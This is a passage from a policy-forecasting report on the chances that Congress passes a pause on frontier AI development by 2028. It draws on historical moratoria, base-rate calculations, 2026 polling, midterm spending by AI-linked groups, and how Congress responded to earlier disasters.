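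Supporters of a federal law also disagreed about whether it should override local rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had imposed its own moratorium and lifted it early in 1977. The Harvard Crimson reported that Harvard lobbied for a federal override, while Kennedy's bill had no strong one. Meanwhile, most companies followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, attribute this partly to the companies' wish to avoid the tighter limits in the bills.

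AI legislation faces the same dispute over state laws as the DNA bills did, and the White House accord gives companies a similar way to look careful. But expert opinion on AI has moved in the opposite direction. In 2023 Amodei thought a pause made little sense, and by 2026 he was calling for slower progress. A pause could still lose support, as the DNA bills did, if another year passes without a serious incident.

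### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze movement, which Irreplaceable has taken as its model, won a large vote in the House but never got a law passed. It wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected a freeze and endorsed President Reagan's arms proposals instead, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate committee kills nuclear-freeze proposal* (1982). In August the House voted 204 to 202 to replace a freeze resolution with a milder substitute, according to Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 590* (1982).

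Democrats gained 26 House seats in that November's midterms. On May 4, 1983, the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. By then it was much weaker than its supporters had wanted. It was not binding, and Reagan's allies had added a clause that would end any freeze unless arms reductions followed within a set time, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. The House Republican leader, Robert Michel, complained that the sponsors no longer knew what their own resolution meant.

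Reagan would almost certainly have vetoed even this version. He said in a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1983) that an immediate freeze would prevent the United States from restoring the balance of forces. In October Kennedy tried to attach a freeze to a bill raising the federal debt limit, but the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set his amendment aside, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317* (1983).

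After midterm gains, a measure that narrowly failed in the House can pass comfortably and still not become law. House Democrats could pass such a measure on an AI pause in 2027, perhaps a resolution urging a "mutual and verifiable" halt with China. Members from competitive districts would find a resolution easier to support than a binding bill, but it would not stop any training.

Nonbinding votes can still help prepare for a binding law. In 1984 the Senate voted 77 to 22 for a nonbinding resolution supporting limits on nuclear testing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Urges Ratification of Nuclear Test Pacts*. Congress enacted the test moratorium eight years later.

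### Why Congress never banned human cloning

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Few people wanted anyone to clone humans. President Clinton barred federal funding for it within ten days and asked private researchers to hold off. His bioethics commission then recommended a law imposing a moratorium of three to five years, as Herzog and Parson recount. Clinton proposed such a law, but Congress has never passed one.

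Members agreed on banning the cloning of babies but not on banning the cloning of embryos for research. A scientist can implant a cloned embryo to start a pregnancy or destroy it to take stem cells for medical research. Opponents of abortion wanted to ban both uses, while many scientists, patient groups and biotechnology companies wanted to ban only implantation. When Senate Republicans tried to bring up a broad ban in February 1998, they got 42 of the 60 votes they needed for cloture.

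In July 2001 the House voted 265 to 162 to ban human cloning for both reproduction and research, with criminal penalties even for scientists who cloned cells only for research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Approves Strict Ban on Human Cloning* (2001). The Center for Genetics and Society counted 200 of 221 Republicans and 63 of 210 Democrats in favor. A rival bill would have imposed a ten-year moratorium only on cloning babies. BioCentury's *House passes cloning ban* (2003) reports that in February 2003 the House rejected the narrower ban by 231 to 174, then passed the broad one again by 241 to 155.

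President George W. Bush supported the broad cloning ban, according to the National Catholic Register's *Senate to Take Up Cloning Ban Amid Continuing Adult Stem Cell Success*. His party controlled the Senate in 2003, but Republican senators Sam Brownback and Orrin Hatch sponsored competing bills. The Senate voted on neither, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003*. In 2007 a Democratic House rejected the narrower ban by 213 votes to 204.

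Each side of the cloning debate preferred no law to the other side's. Opponents of abortion thought a narrow ban would approve the destruction of embryos, while supporters of medical research thought a broad one would end promising work. Spivak and colleagues suggest other likely reasons why no law passed, including a lack of demand for cloning and a general dislike of regulation. A law also seemed less urgent after the Food and Drug Administration announced in 1998 that nobody could legally clone a human without its approval.

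People who want AI development to slow down are similarly divided. Some want a permanent ban on superintelligence, some a temporary pause, and others licensing or a limit on self-improvement. A large majority could want Congress to act even if no single bill had enough votes to pass. The comparison is imperfect because the two sides in the cloning dispute disagreed about whether destroying an embryo was wrong, which left little room for compromise. Members of Congress, by contrast, can negotiate over the length of an AI pause or its compute threshold.

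### Facial recognition

In June 2020 Democrats in both chambers introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using facial recognition until Congress expressly allowed it. Detroit police had wrongly arrested Robert Williams because of a faulty match. Vanian (2020) noted that even a milder bill from the previous November, which would have required federal police to get a court order, had made no progress.

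The sponsors reintroduced the moratorium on biometric surveillance in 2021, with Bernie Sanders among the cosponsors, according to Biometric Update's *US federal lawmakers reintroduce biometric surveillance moratorium*. It did not get a vote in either chamber, although Democrats controlled both chambers and the White House. A third version followed in 2023. By February 2026 the sponsors had a narrower bill that would stop only the two main immigration enforcement agencies from using the technology, according to the Office of Pramila Jayapal's *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026).

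Congress did not pass the moratorium bills, even though they were aimed at government use, as the ACLU (2021) explained, and would have let private companies keep developing the technology. A bill to limit facial recognition in airports, sponsored by the Oregon Democrat Jeff Merkley and the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, has been in committee since May 2025, according to LegiScan's *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025* (2025).

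In June 2020 Amazon stopped selling its facial recognition software to police for a year and said it hoped Congress would use the year to write rules. Congress did not, and Amazon extended the halt indefinitely. This weakens the argument that a pause on AI would give Congress time to write good legislation. But police could still buy from other companies, so Congress was under little pressure to act. A halt to all frontier training would put far more pressure on it.

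### Halts by scientists

The best-known voluntary moratorium came before the recombinant DNA bills. In July 1974 a committee of leading biologists, chaired by Paul Berg of Stanford, asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment until they understood the hazards better. Some researchers thought the fear was exaggerated, but Herzog and Parson report that everyone complied.

About 150 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California. They sorted experiments by estimated risk and set safety measures for each level. They then agreed to resume most of the research, ending a full halt of about seven months, but continued to bar the most dangerous kinds.

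The biologists had advantages that AI companies lack. They gave up only certain experiments for a short time, and few of them had investors waiting for a product. Many also depended on NIH grants, so the agency could enforce the guidelines that replaced the moratorium. Even so, in early 1977 two researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, each cloned a rat gene using a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan concludes that the breach began as a misunderstanding, and notes that intense competition had pushed laboratories to pass on NIH decisions by telephone.

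Influenza researchers tried something similar in January 2012, after two teams altered a deadly bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. They announced a 60-day halt to such work and extended it to about a year.

Frontier AI has fewer leading developers than genetic engineering had in 1974, which should make an agreement easier to reach. But each developer would give up far more, and any company that suspected a rival of continuing in secret would have a strong reason to restart. The most realistic voluntary halt is probably a short one with a fixed purpose, such as agreeing on safety tests.

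### Halts by the executive branch

In October 2014, after several accidents with dangerous microbes in federal laboratories, the Obama White House stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function research, experiments that can make a virus deadlier or more contagious. The pause covered influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It affected 21 projects, but the NIH later let ten continue. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the government adopted a new process for reviewing such experiments.

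Congress did not have to vote, so the White House could act within months of the accidents. But the order controlled only federal money. The White House asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily and could not require them to.

In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded gain-of-function research they considered dangerous, pending a new policy from his administration. He is therefore willing to stop research he thinks could cause a catastrophe. However, he believed such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and no large industry depended on it. He would probably need to see AI as a comparable threat before accepting a pause.

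A halt can also continue because nobody acts to end it. Federal rules from 1975 required an ethics board to approve government-funded research on in vitro fertilization. The board lost its budget in 1980, but the rule stayed in force, so the government could not fund this research until Congress removed the requirement in 1993. Clinics kept working with private money, and the government had little influence over what they did.

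The Sanders-Casar pause could similarly last for years if Congress failed to fund the new department, though the companies it stopped would press for the money. Cook-Deegan points out that people sometimes say "moratorium" to mean "a ban I don't want to call a ban", and opponents of the bill are likely to say that the pause is such a ban.

### Fourteen proposals and nine laws

The table combines these failures with the halts that Congress enacted. It covers proposals since 1971 to stop or restrict the funding, testing, development or government use of a technology. It leaves out the AI bills because they are still pending.

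Two of the enacted halts concerned fetal research. In 1974, Congress suspended federal support for research on living fetuses until a commission could study the ethics, and in 1985 it limited such research again. Reagan vetoed the 1985 bill, and Congress overrode him by 380 to 32 in the House and 89 to 7 in the Senate. But he objected to the bill's detailed instructions for running the NIH, so the override is weak evidence that Congress would defend a moratorium that a president opposed.

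| Proposal | Year it became law | Binding on private actors? | President opposed? | Years from first serious attempt to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliner funding | 1971 | No | Yes | Under 1 |
| Fetal research | 1974 | No | No | 1 |
| Recombinant DNA (1977–78) | Never | Yes | No | – |
| New reactors after Three Mile Island (1979) | Never | Yes | In part | – |
| Nuclear freeze (1982–83) | Never | No | Yes | – |
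| Anti-satellite tests | 1985 | No | Yes | 2 |
| Fetal research again | 1985 | No | No | Uncertain |
| Nuclear tests | 1992 | No | Yes | 6 |
| Embryo research funding | 1996 | No | In part | Under 1 |
| Human cloning (1997–2015) | Never | Yes | No | – |
| Total Information Awareness | 2003 | No | Yes | Under 1 |
| Heritable embryo editing | 2015 | Indirectly | No | Under 1 |
| Facial recognition (2020–26) | Never | No | No clear position | – |
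| Central bank digital currency | 2026 | No | No | 4 |

The years are approximate, and some entries are judgment calls. The recombinant DNA bills would mostly have regulated research, but they are among the closest examples of Congress trying to bind private scientists. After Three Mile Island, President Jimmy Carter accepted a short break in reactor licensing but wanted nuclear power to continue.

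Six of the eight halts with a known timetable took two years or less. Supporters of an AI pause have slightly longer, so lack of time alone would not rule it out. But most of the fast cases passed as part of larger bills. Spivak and colleagues found the same pattern in stem cell policy, where 15 of the 22 measures that passed between 1998 and 2015 were spending bills that carried the ban on funding embryo research.

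### How much the base rate depends on the cases chosen

Nine of the 14 proposals (64%) became law, but that rate depends heavily on which proposals are counted. It would be a misleading starting point for forecasting an AI pause because none of the nine directly ordered private companies to stop.

It also depends on what counts as one attempt. Members of Congress introduced cloning bans in ten successive Congresses, from 1997 to 2015. A forecast for the end of 2028 covers essentially one Congress, so it makes sense to count a proposal once for each Congress in which it was a live issue. Counted this way, the nine successful proposals took 16 attempts, including four for the nuclear test moratorium and three for the digital currency ban. The failed proposals add 18 more: ten for cloning, four for facial recognition, two for the nuclear freeze, and one each for recombinant DNA and new reactors.

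All 12 attempts in this class failed, a success rate of 0%, but that doesn't prove a thirteenth would fail. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The estimated chance of success on the next attempt is then 1 in 14, or about 7%.

| Reference class | Attempts | Laws | Simple rate | Rate with Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
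| All proposals | 14 | 9 | 64% | 63% |
| President opposed, at least in part | 7 | 5 | 71% | 67% |
| All proposals, counted per Congress | 34 | 9 | 26% | 28% |
| Directly binding on private actors | 3 | 0 | 0% | 20% |
| Directly binding, counted per Congress | 12 | 0 | 0% | 7% |
| Individual recombinant DNA measures and cloning bans | 39 | 0 | 0% | 2% |
| Directly binding and opposed by the president | 1 | 0 | 0% | 33% |

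The 39 individual measures are the 16 on recombinant DNA and 23 cloning bans that Spivak and colleagues list. Their 2% is close to the share of all bills that become law in a typical recent Congress. But counting individual measures overstates the number of separate failures, because several members often introduce nearly identical bills.

The rate for proposals that presidents opposed looks surprisingly high because presidents usually ignore bills that are stuck in committee and speak out against those that might pass. The bills they are known to have opposed had already done unusually well, so the high rate does not mean that a president's opposition helps a bill.

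The last class fits an AI pause best, but it is almost useless because it contains only one case, and Carter only partly opposed a halt to new reactors. The 33% comes almost entirely from the imaginary success that Laplace's rule adds. Including the offshore drilling riders would raise the simple rate from zero to one in two. They began under Reagan, whose interior secretary, James Watt, wanted to lease almost the entire coast. But the riders worked only because companies needed a federal lease, and AI companies need no such permission to train a model.

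The success rate for private technology would also rise, to five in eight cases, if the count included Congress's bans on PCBs, undetectable guns, biological weapons, most intoxicating hemp products and a Chinese-owned TikTok. But presidents signed all five laws without a veto fight. These cases show that Congress can stop private activity when the president agrees, and an AI pause currently lacks the president's support.

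### What the list misses

Successful moratoria are easier to find than failed ones because they result in a law. In November 1983 the Senate voted 50 to 42 against urging a joint suspension of flight tests for new multiple-warhead missiles, as Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 329* (1983) records. Few histories of the nuclear freeze mention this vote. Adding ten such overlooked failures to the list would lower the overall success rate from 64% to 38%.

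The legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes a bias in the other direction. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he argues that people underestimate how often governments and companies hold back from a promising technology. Weapons that nobody built get less attention than those that were built, and historians may assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases, though he says many need further study. The cases include most of the more than 30 nuclear weapons programs that countries started or considered.

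This is good evidence that people sometimes give up powerful technologies. It is weaker evidence about Congress, since many of the decisions came from military planners or governments that could cancel their own projects. Some cases may not involve restraint. Electric cars, for example, lost ground to gasoline cars in the early twentieth century at least partly because their batteries performed badly.

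AI Impacts uses a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case qualifies only if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would mainly fall on others. Its researchers also try to record how much value the person or organization gave up. Several congressional moratoria would do poorly on this test. The Federal Reserve had no plan to issue a digital dollar, and many members of Congress opposed the supersonic airliner because they thought it was a waste of money.

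Maas doubts that AI is a good candidate for restraint. He observes that technologies were easier to stop when they took a long time to develop and earned nothing during that time, when one institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. AI companies already sell their models, and several are competing to build better ones. Public opinion is the condition most likely to have shifted in favor of a pause, because concern about AI has grown since he wrote.

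The most useful reference class to start from is private technology counted per Congress, even though 10 of its 12 attempts concern cloning. In most of those Congresses the president wanted some kind of ban, so the 7% figure is probably too high for a measure that Trump opposes. But AI gets far more attention in Congress than cloning did for most of that period. A starting estimate of about 5% seems reasonable, with a plausible range of 2% to 10%, before accounting for current public opinion or the chance of another serious AI incident.

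## Whether public concern changes votes in Congress

Most Americans, including about half of Republicans, want AI development to slow down. But support for a pause varies a lot with how pollsters ask the question, and few voters seem to choose a candidate because of frontier AI. Public concern gives Democrats a good reason to pass AI legislation in 2027, but most Republicans only a weak reason to defy Trump on a pause.

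### What the polls found

The table lists five national polls from September 2026. The figures come from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (The Straits Times), *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams), *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), and *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (Irtafax, 2026), a Ukrainian account of Politico's poll.

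| Poll | Sample | Question | Overall | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | How fast AI is developing in the US | 64% too fast, 8% too slow | 76% too fast | 54% too fast |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to September 20 | 1,277 adults | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad | – | – |
| Politico, September 13–15 | Over 2,000 people in each of six countries | Whether to pause or continue work on more powerful AI | 45% to 51% pause, depending on the country | – | 44% pause, 40% continue (2024 Trump voters) |
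| Data for Progress, released September 9 | Over 1,300 likely voters | The Sanders-Casar bill | 68% support, 25% oppose | 72% support | 63% support |
| Bryson Gillette, late September | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose | – | – |

In a survey by Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, 61% of respondents thought humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI. The firm defined this as a system that outdoes people in almost every area, such as science, strategy and persuasion.

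Politico's poll is the most direct test of support for a pause alone. People could agree that AI was already advanced enough and that further development should pause, or that work on more powerful models should continue because of the benefits. (Public First, the firm that ran the poll, is not the American political network of the same name.)

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found much more Republican support, but its question combined the temporary pause with the permanent ban on superintelligence, and some respondents may have supported only one of them. The firm also published its results four days before Trump began dismissing calls for a slowdown, whereas Politico was still conducting its poll when he did so.

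For *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Americans that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they thought he held. Republican support for the Sanders-Casar bill would probably fall if Trump campaigned against it by name.

The public was concerned about the speed of AI before the summer's incidents. In February 2026, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). At the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats thought so. AP-NORC's September figure for Republicans was lower, but pollsters use different panels and answer options, so Republicans may not have changed their minds.

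The Hugging Face breach does not seem to have created a new majority in public opinion, though Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was harming society rose slightly, from 36% in August to 39% in September. Politicians' positions moved much more over the summer.

### What happens when a question mentions China or costs

Voters still prefer caution when a pollster mentions international competition. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, about eight in ten of 1,001 registered voters preferred a careful approach over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

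In a 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates caution, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to AI over racing to be first. This wording makes limits on AI sound easy to support, because a careful approach could mean anything from an audit to a halt. But the institute's director, Daniel Colson, told TIME in *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* that people did not seem to see stopping AI development as an option.

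*Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 adults CBS News and YouGov interviewed on September 16–18, 2026, wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States needed AI to be competitive and had to develop it faster than China. Someone can believe that and still support a temporary halt to the largest training runs. But opponents will describe a pause as stopping AI, which would probably put off many voters who like the idea of slowing down.

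China matters more to Republicans than to Democrats. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults in June, found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. In Politico's poll, nearly half of Trump voters said the country must not fall behind in AI even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

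Pew also found that 36% of Americans thought China was ahead in AI, and only 12% thought the United States was. This makes it harder to use one of the better arguments for a pause, which is that the American lead gives the country time to stop. Advocates can make that argument to members of Congress, but voters who think China is already ahead will expect a pause to put the United States further behind.

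Pollsters have mostly asked whether people would support AI rules with mild downsides. In a 2025 Gallup poll cited in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025), 80% of adults wanted the government to keep safety and security rules for AI even if they slowed its development. Slower development is an abstract downside, and many people who think AI is moving too fast would consider it a benefit. Pollsters would learn more by asking about a pause that China did not join and that lowered the value of retirement accounts, since opponents will raise both points in any real campaign.

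### Whether concern about AI moved votes

The NBC exit poll is the main evidence that AI influenced the midterms. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* describes the combined 56% as referring to AI and data centers together. Under either description, the poll doesn't show how many people based their vote on the risks of frontier models.

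It probably overstates the effect of data centers too, because a voter can call many issues major when asked about each one. The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher. In the CBS exit poll, most Republicans opposed having a data center in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

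The best argument that opposition to data centers helped Democrats comes from an August survey of 1,000 adults, which its researchers describe in *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026). Among people who opposed data centers in their communities, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opponents still leaned toward Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But the survey can't show whether people opposed data centers before they favored Democrats. Trump had praised data centers loudly, so some people may have turned against them because they already disliked him.

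Two Texas Republicans, Governor Greg Abbott and Attorney General Ken Paxton, changed their positions on data centers late and still lost. Abbott had wanted Texas to be the center of AI development, but he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for data centers. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio also lost, after his own party's campaign committee had called data centers an "anchor" around his neck. But Democrats won almost everywhere, so these defeats are weak evidence of how much any one issue hurt Republicans.

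### The data center votes

Talking Points Memo reported that voters approved 40 of 41 local measures to limit data centers in November, including a 180-day moratorium in Maine and a construction ban in Ohio. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that about 33 restrictive measures passed out of roughly 45 on the ballot. The two counts probably include different kinds of measures, but both show the industry losing most of the votes.

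The votes were mainly about living near a data center. In the August survey, 65% of adults opposed one in their community, including 52% of Republicans. When the researchers asked people to explain why in their own words, 28% mentioned environmental damage, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed general distrust of AI or the industry.

Someone who votes against a data center because of its water use might not object to training the same model in another state. A pause would not satisfy that voter, because existing data centers could keep running released models. These measures do show that Republican voters will restrict the AI industry when its data centers burden them directly. Members of Congress can respond by supporting local control over data center construction without taking a position on frontier models.

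Americans worry more about AI-enabled hacking and job losses than about human extinction, the danger that advocates of a pause usually put first. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% of Americans, including majorities in both parties, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing. A third saw a high risk of human extinction, including 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A campaign for a pause that focused on hacking would reach more Republicans than one that focused on extinction.

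### What the industry and its opponents spent

Two networks of political committees spent most of the money devoted to AI policy in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter oversight. Its fundraising arm had raised $80 million by the fall, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

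Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's higher success rate is misleading because the group gave heavily to candidates in safe seats, and most of its candidates in competitive races lost.

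The networks fought each other mainly in primaries, where fewer people vote and advertising can introduce an unknown candidate. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks largely stayed out of the general election. The table also includes Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group critical of the industry, and the Illinois result from Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

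| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York House seat, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8 million against Alex Bores. Public First: $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| Illinois House seat, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $1 million for Melissa Bean | Bean won |
| North Carolina House seat, Democratic primary | Public First: over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
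| South Carolina Senate seat | Leading the Future and an allied group: $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
| Montana House seat | Leading the Future: over $500,000 for Aaron Flint, a Republican. Guardrails Alliance: over $1 million against him | Flint lost |
| California House seat | Guardrails Alliance: over $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat, and $300,000 for Angela Gonzalez-Torres | Gomez lost |

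The defeat of Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, became the best-known warning to politicians who want to regulate the industry. But Public First spent almost twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him, so money alone doesn't explain his loss. His defeat also hurt Leading the Future, because Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to the group after OpenAI employees protested.

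Candidates who win with a political network's help do not always support its agenda. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that the network's donors oppose.

Neither of the large networks, Public First and Leading the Future, wants a pause. The chief executive of Anthropic, Public First's biggest known donor, calls a pause undesirable. Public First backed Celeste Maloy and Leading the Future backed Jay Obernolte, both Republicans in Congress who have worked on AI safety, but neither has proposed halting frontier development. Irreplaceable's seven-figure campaign for a freeze is tiny compared with the two networks, so a member who voted for a pause could expect little financial help from the pause's supporters.

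Opponents of a pause also have an easier task, because 41 senators can block a bill. Leading the Future therefore does not need to elect a majority that agrees with it. The network plans to spend again in 2028.

Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, thinks members will now fear voters more than pro-AI spending. That seems plausible for Democrats. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, a possible presidential candidate, said in his victory speech that technology executives were building bunkers while warning that their own products could cause human extinction. He did not call for a pause, but Democrats outside the party's left wing can evidently talk about the danger of extinction without expecting to lose votes.

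### How often popular proposals become law

In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published *Testing Theories of American Politics*, the best-known study of whether American policy follows public opinion. They took 1,779 survey questions asked between 1981 and 2002 about proposed policy changes and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. For each proposal, they estimated the views of people with average incomes and people near the top of the income scale, and counted the major interest groups for and against it.

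"Testing Theories of American Politics", a 2014 paper by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, found that average citizens' opinions had almost no independent effect on policy after accounting for the preferences of affluent citizens and interest groups. Proposed changes with narrow majority support became policy about 30% of the time, and those with 80% support about 43% of the time.

Other researchers dispute the conclusion about average citizens. Omar Bashir showed in 2015 that Gilens and Page's statistical model tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income people, because their opinions are so similar to those of the affluent. In 2017 J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found only 185 proposals on which majorities of the middle-income and affluent groups disagreed. The affluent got what they wanted on 53% of those. These replies suggest that average citizens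 are less powerless than they seemed, but the status quo still has an advantage.

By a rough calculation, a proposal with 68% public support would have about a 37% chance of adoption within four years, or about 21% within two years if the chance stayed constant over time. This assumes that the 68% figure from Data for Progress is right and that the chance of adoption rises steadily with public support between the two rates that Gilens and Page found.

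That is far too high for a pause on frontier AI. The proposals Gilens and Page studied included many that the president favored or could carry out without Congress, and many that no powerful industry opposed. A pause has neither advantage, and Politico's results suggest that support is well below 68% when people have to choose between pausing and continuing.

Gun control is a useful comparison because it has both high public support and organized opposition. After a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers. The following April, a bill to expand the checks, which President Barack Obama actively supported, got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Many gun owners cared about the issue more than most supporters of the bill did, and they were concentrated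 in states whose senators could block it.

### A Republican member's choice

Public opinion gives Republicans in Congress some room to disagree with Trump on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling it (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Large majorities in both parties thought keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. Only about half of the Republicans polled thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

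But most of the remaining Republicans represent safe seats, so they have to think first about their primary voters. Suppose those voters split like the Trump voters in Politico's poll, with 44% for a pause and 40% against. If voting for a pause won over one in twenty of its supporters but lost the member one in ten of its opponents, the member would gain 2.2 percentage points and lose 4. Those rates are invented, but they show how a member could lose votes by taking the more popular side. Trump would tell opponents that the vote was a betrayal, while few supporters currently choose a candidate based on support for a pause.

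Trump can still end the careers of Republicans who oppose him. He targeted Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, who had voted to convict him in his 2021 impeachment trial, and Cassidy finished third in the 2026 Republican primary. According to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026), the AI super PAC Leading the Future then backed Julia Letlow, Trump's choice for the seat. A Republican who voted to override a Trump veto of a pause could face a challenger with both Trump's endorsement and the AI industry's money.

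Voting for a pause would be less risky for members who are retiring or who have already won their last primary before the end of 2028. It would also be safer if so many Republicans supported a pause together that Trump could not punish them all. Most other members could more easily respond to worried voters by supporting audits or an emergency shutdown power. Either would let them campaign on keeping AI under human control without defending a halt that China might not join.

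## Whether a disaster or an agreement with China would change the outcome

A serious AI disaster would make Congress much more likely to pass an AI law, but the law would probably give officials new powers and let them decide whether to stop training. An agreement with China could stop training in both countries, but President Trump might carry it out through voluntary promises from companies, without a vote in Congress. Either event would raise the chance of a pause becoming law, but it would raise the chance of some other response more.

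### What Congress did after earlier disasters

After most of the disasters below, a federal agency stopped the dangerous activity within days or weeks. Congress usually wrote new rules later, if at all.

| Disaster | Who stopped the activity | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide birth defects (US publicity in July 1962) | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already kept the drug off the market | Stricter drug approval, October 1962 (Senate 78–0, House 347–0) |
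| Three Mile Island (March 1979) | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licenses | Rejected a halt, then required emergency plans, June 1980 |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill (March 1989) | Nobody. Other tankers kept sailing | Oil Pollution Act, August 1990 (House 360–0, Senate 99–0) |
| September 11 attacks (2001) | The Federal Aviation Administration grounded civilian flights that morning | Patriot Act, October 2001 (House 357–66, Senate 98–1) |
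| Gulf oil spill (April 2010) | The Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling in May | No major drilling safety law |
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes (October 2018 and March 2019) | The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the plane three days after the second crash | Stricter aircraft certification, December 2020 |

Congress had a clear chance to halt a technology after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, and it declined. In July 1979 the Senate rejected an amendment that would have stopped construction permits for new reactors for six months. In November the House voted 254 to 135 against a similar amendment from Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. Democrats controlled both chambers. The accident had caused no immediate deaths, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already stopped licensing new reactors, so members could vote no without letting any start up.

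The thalidomide law passed quickly because Senator Estes Kefauver already had a bill. He had spent more than two years investigating the drug industry, and a committee had just weakened the bill. On July 15, 1962, The Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. President John F. Kennedy signed a stronger version of the bill 87 days later.

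Under the old law, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. The new law required companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for approval before selling it. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts differ in much the same way, so a disaster could push Congress toward the stricter kind of licensing. But Congress did not stop companies from developing drugs while the agency wrote its new rules.

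The Patriot Act became law even faster, 45 days after the attacks. It gave the government surveillance powers, many of which the Justice Department had wanted for years, and President George W. Bush was eager to sign it. A law that gave Trump's officials emergency powers over AI companies might pass just as easily. Trump could present it as strengthening his administration, while a mandatory pause would commit him to a policy he has rejected.

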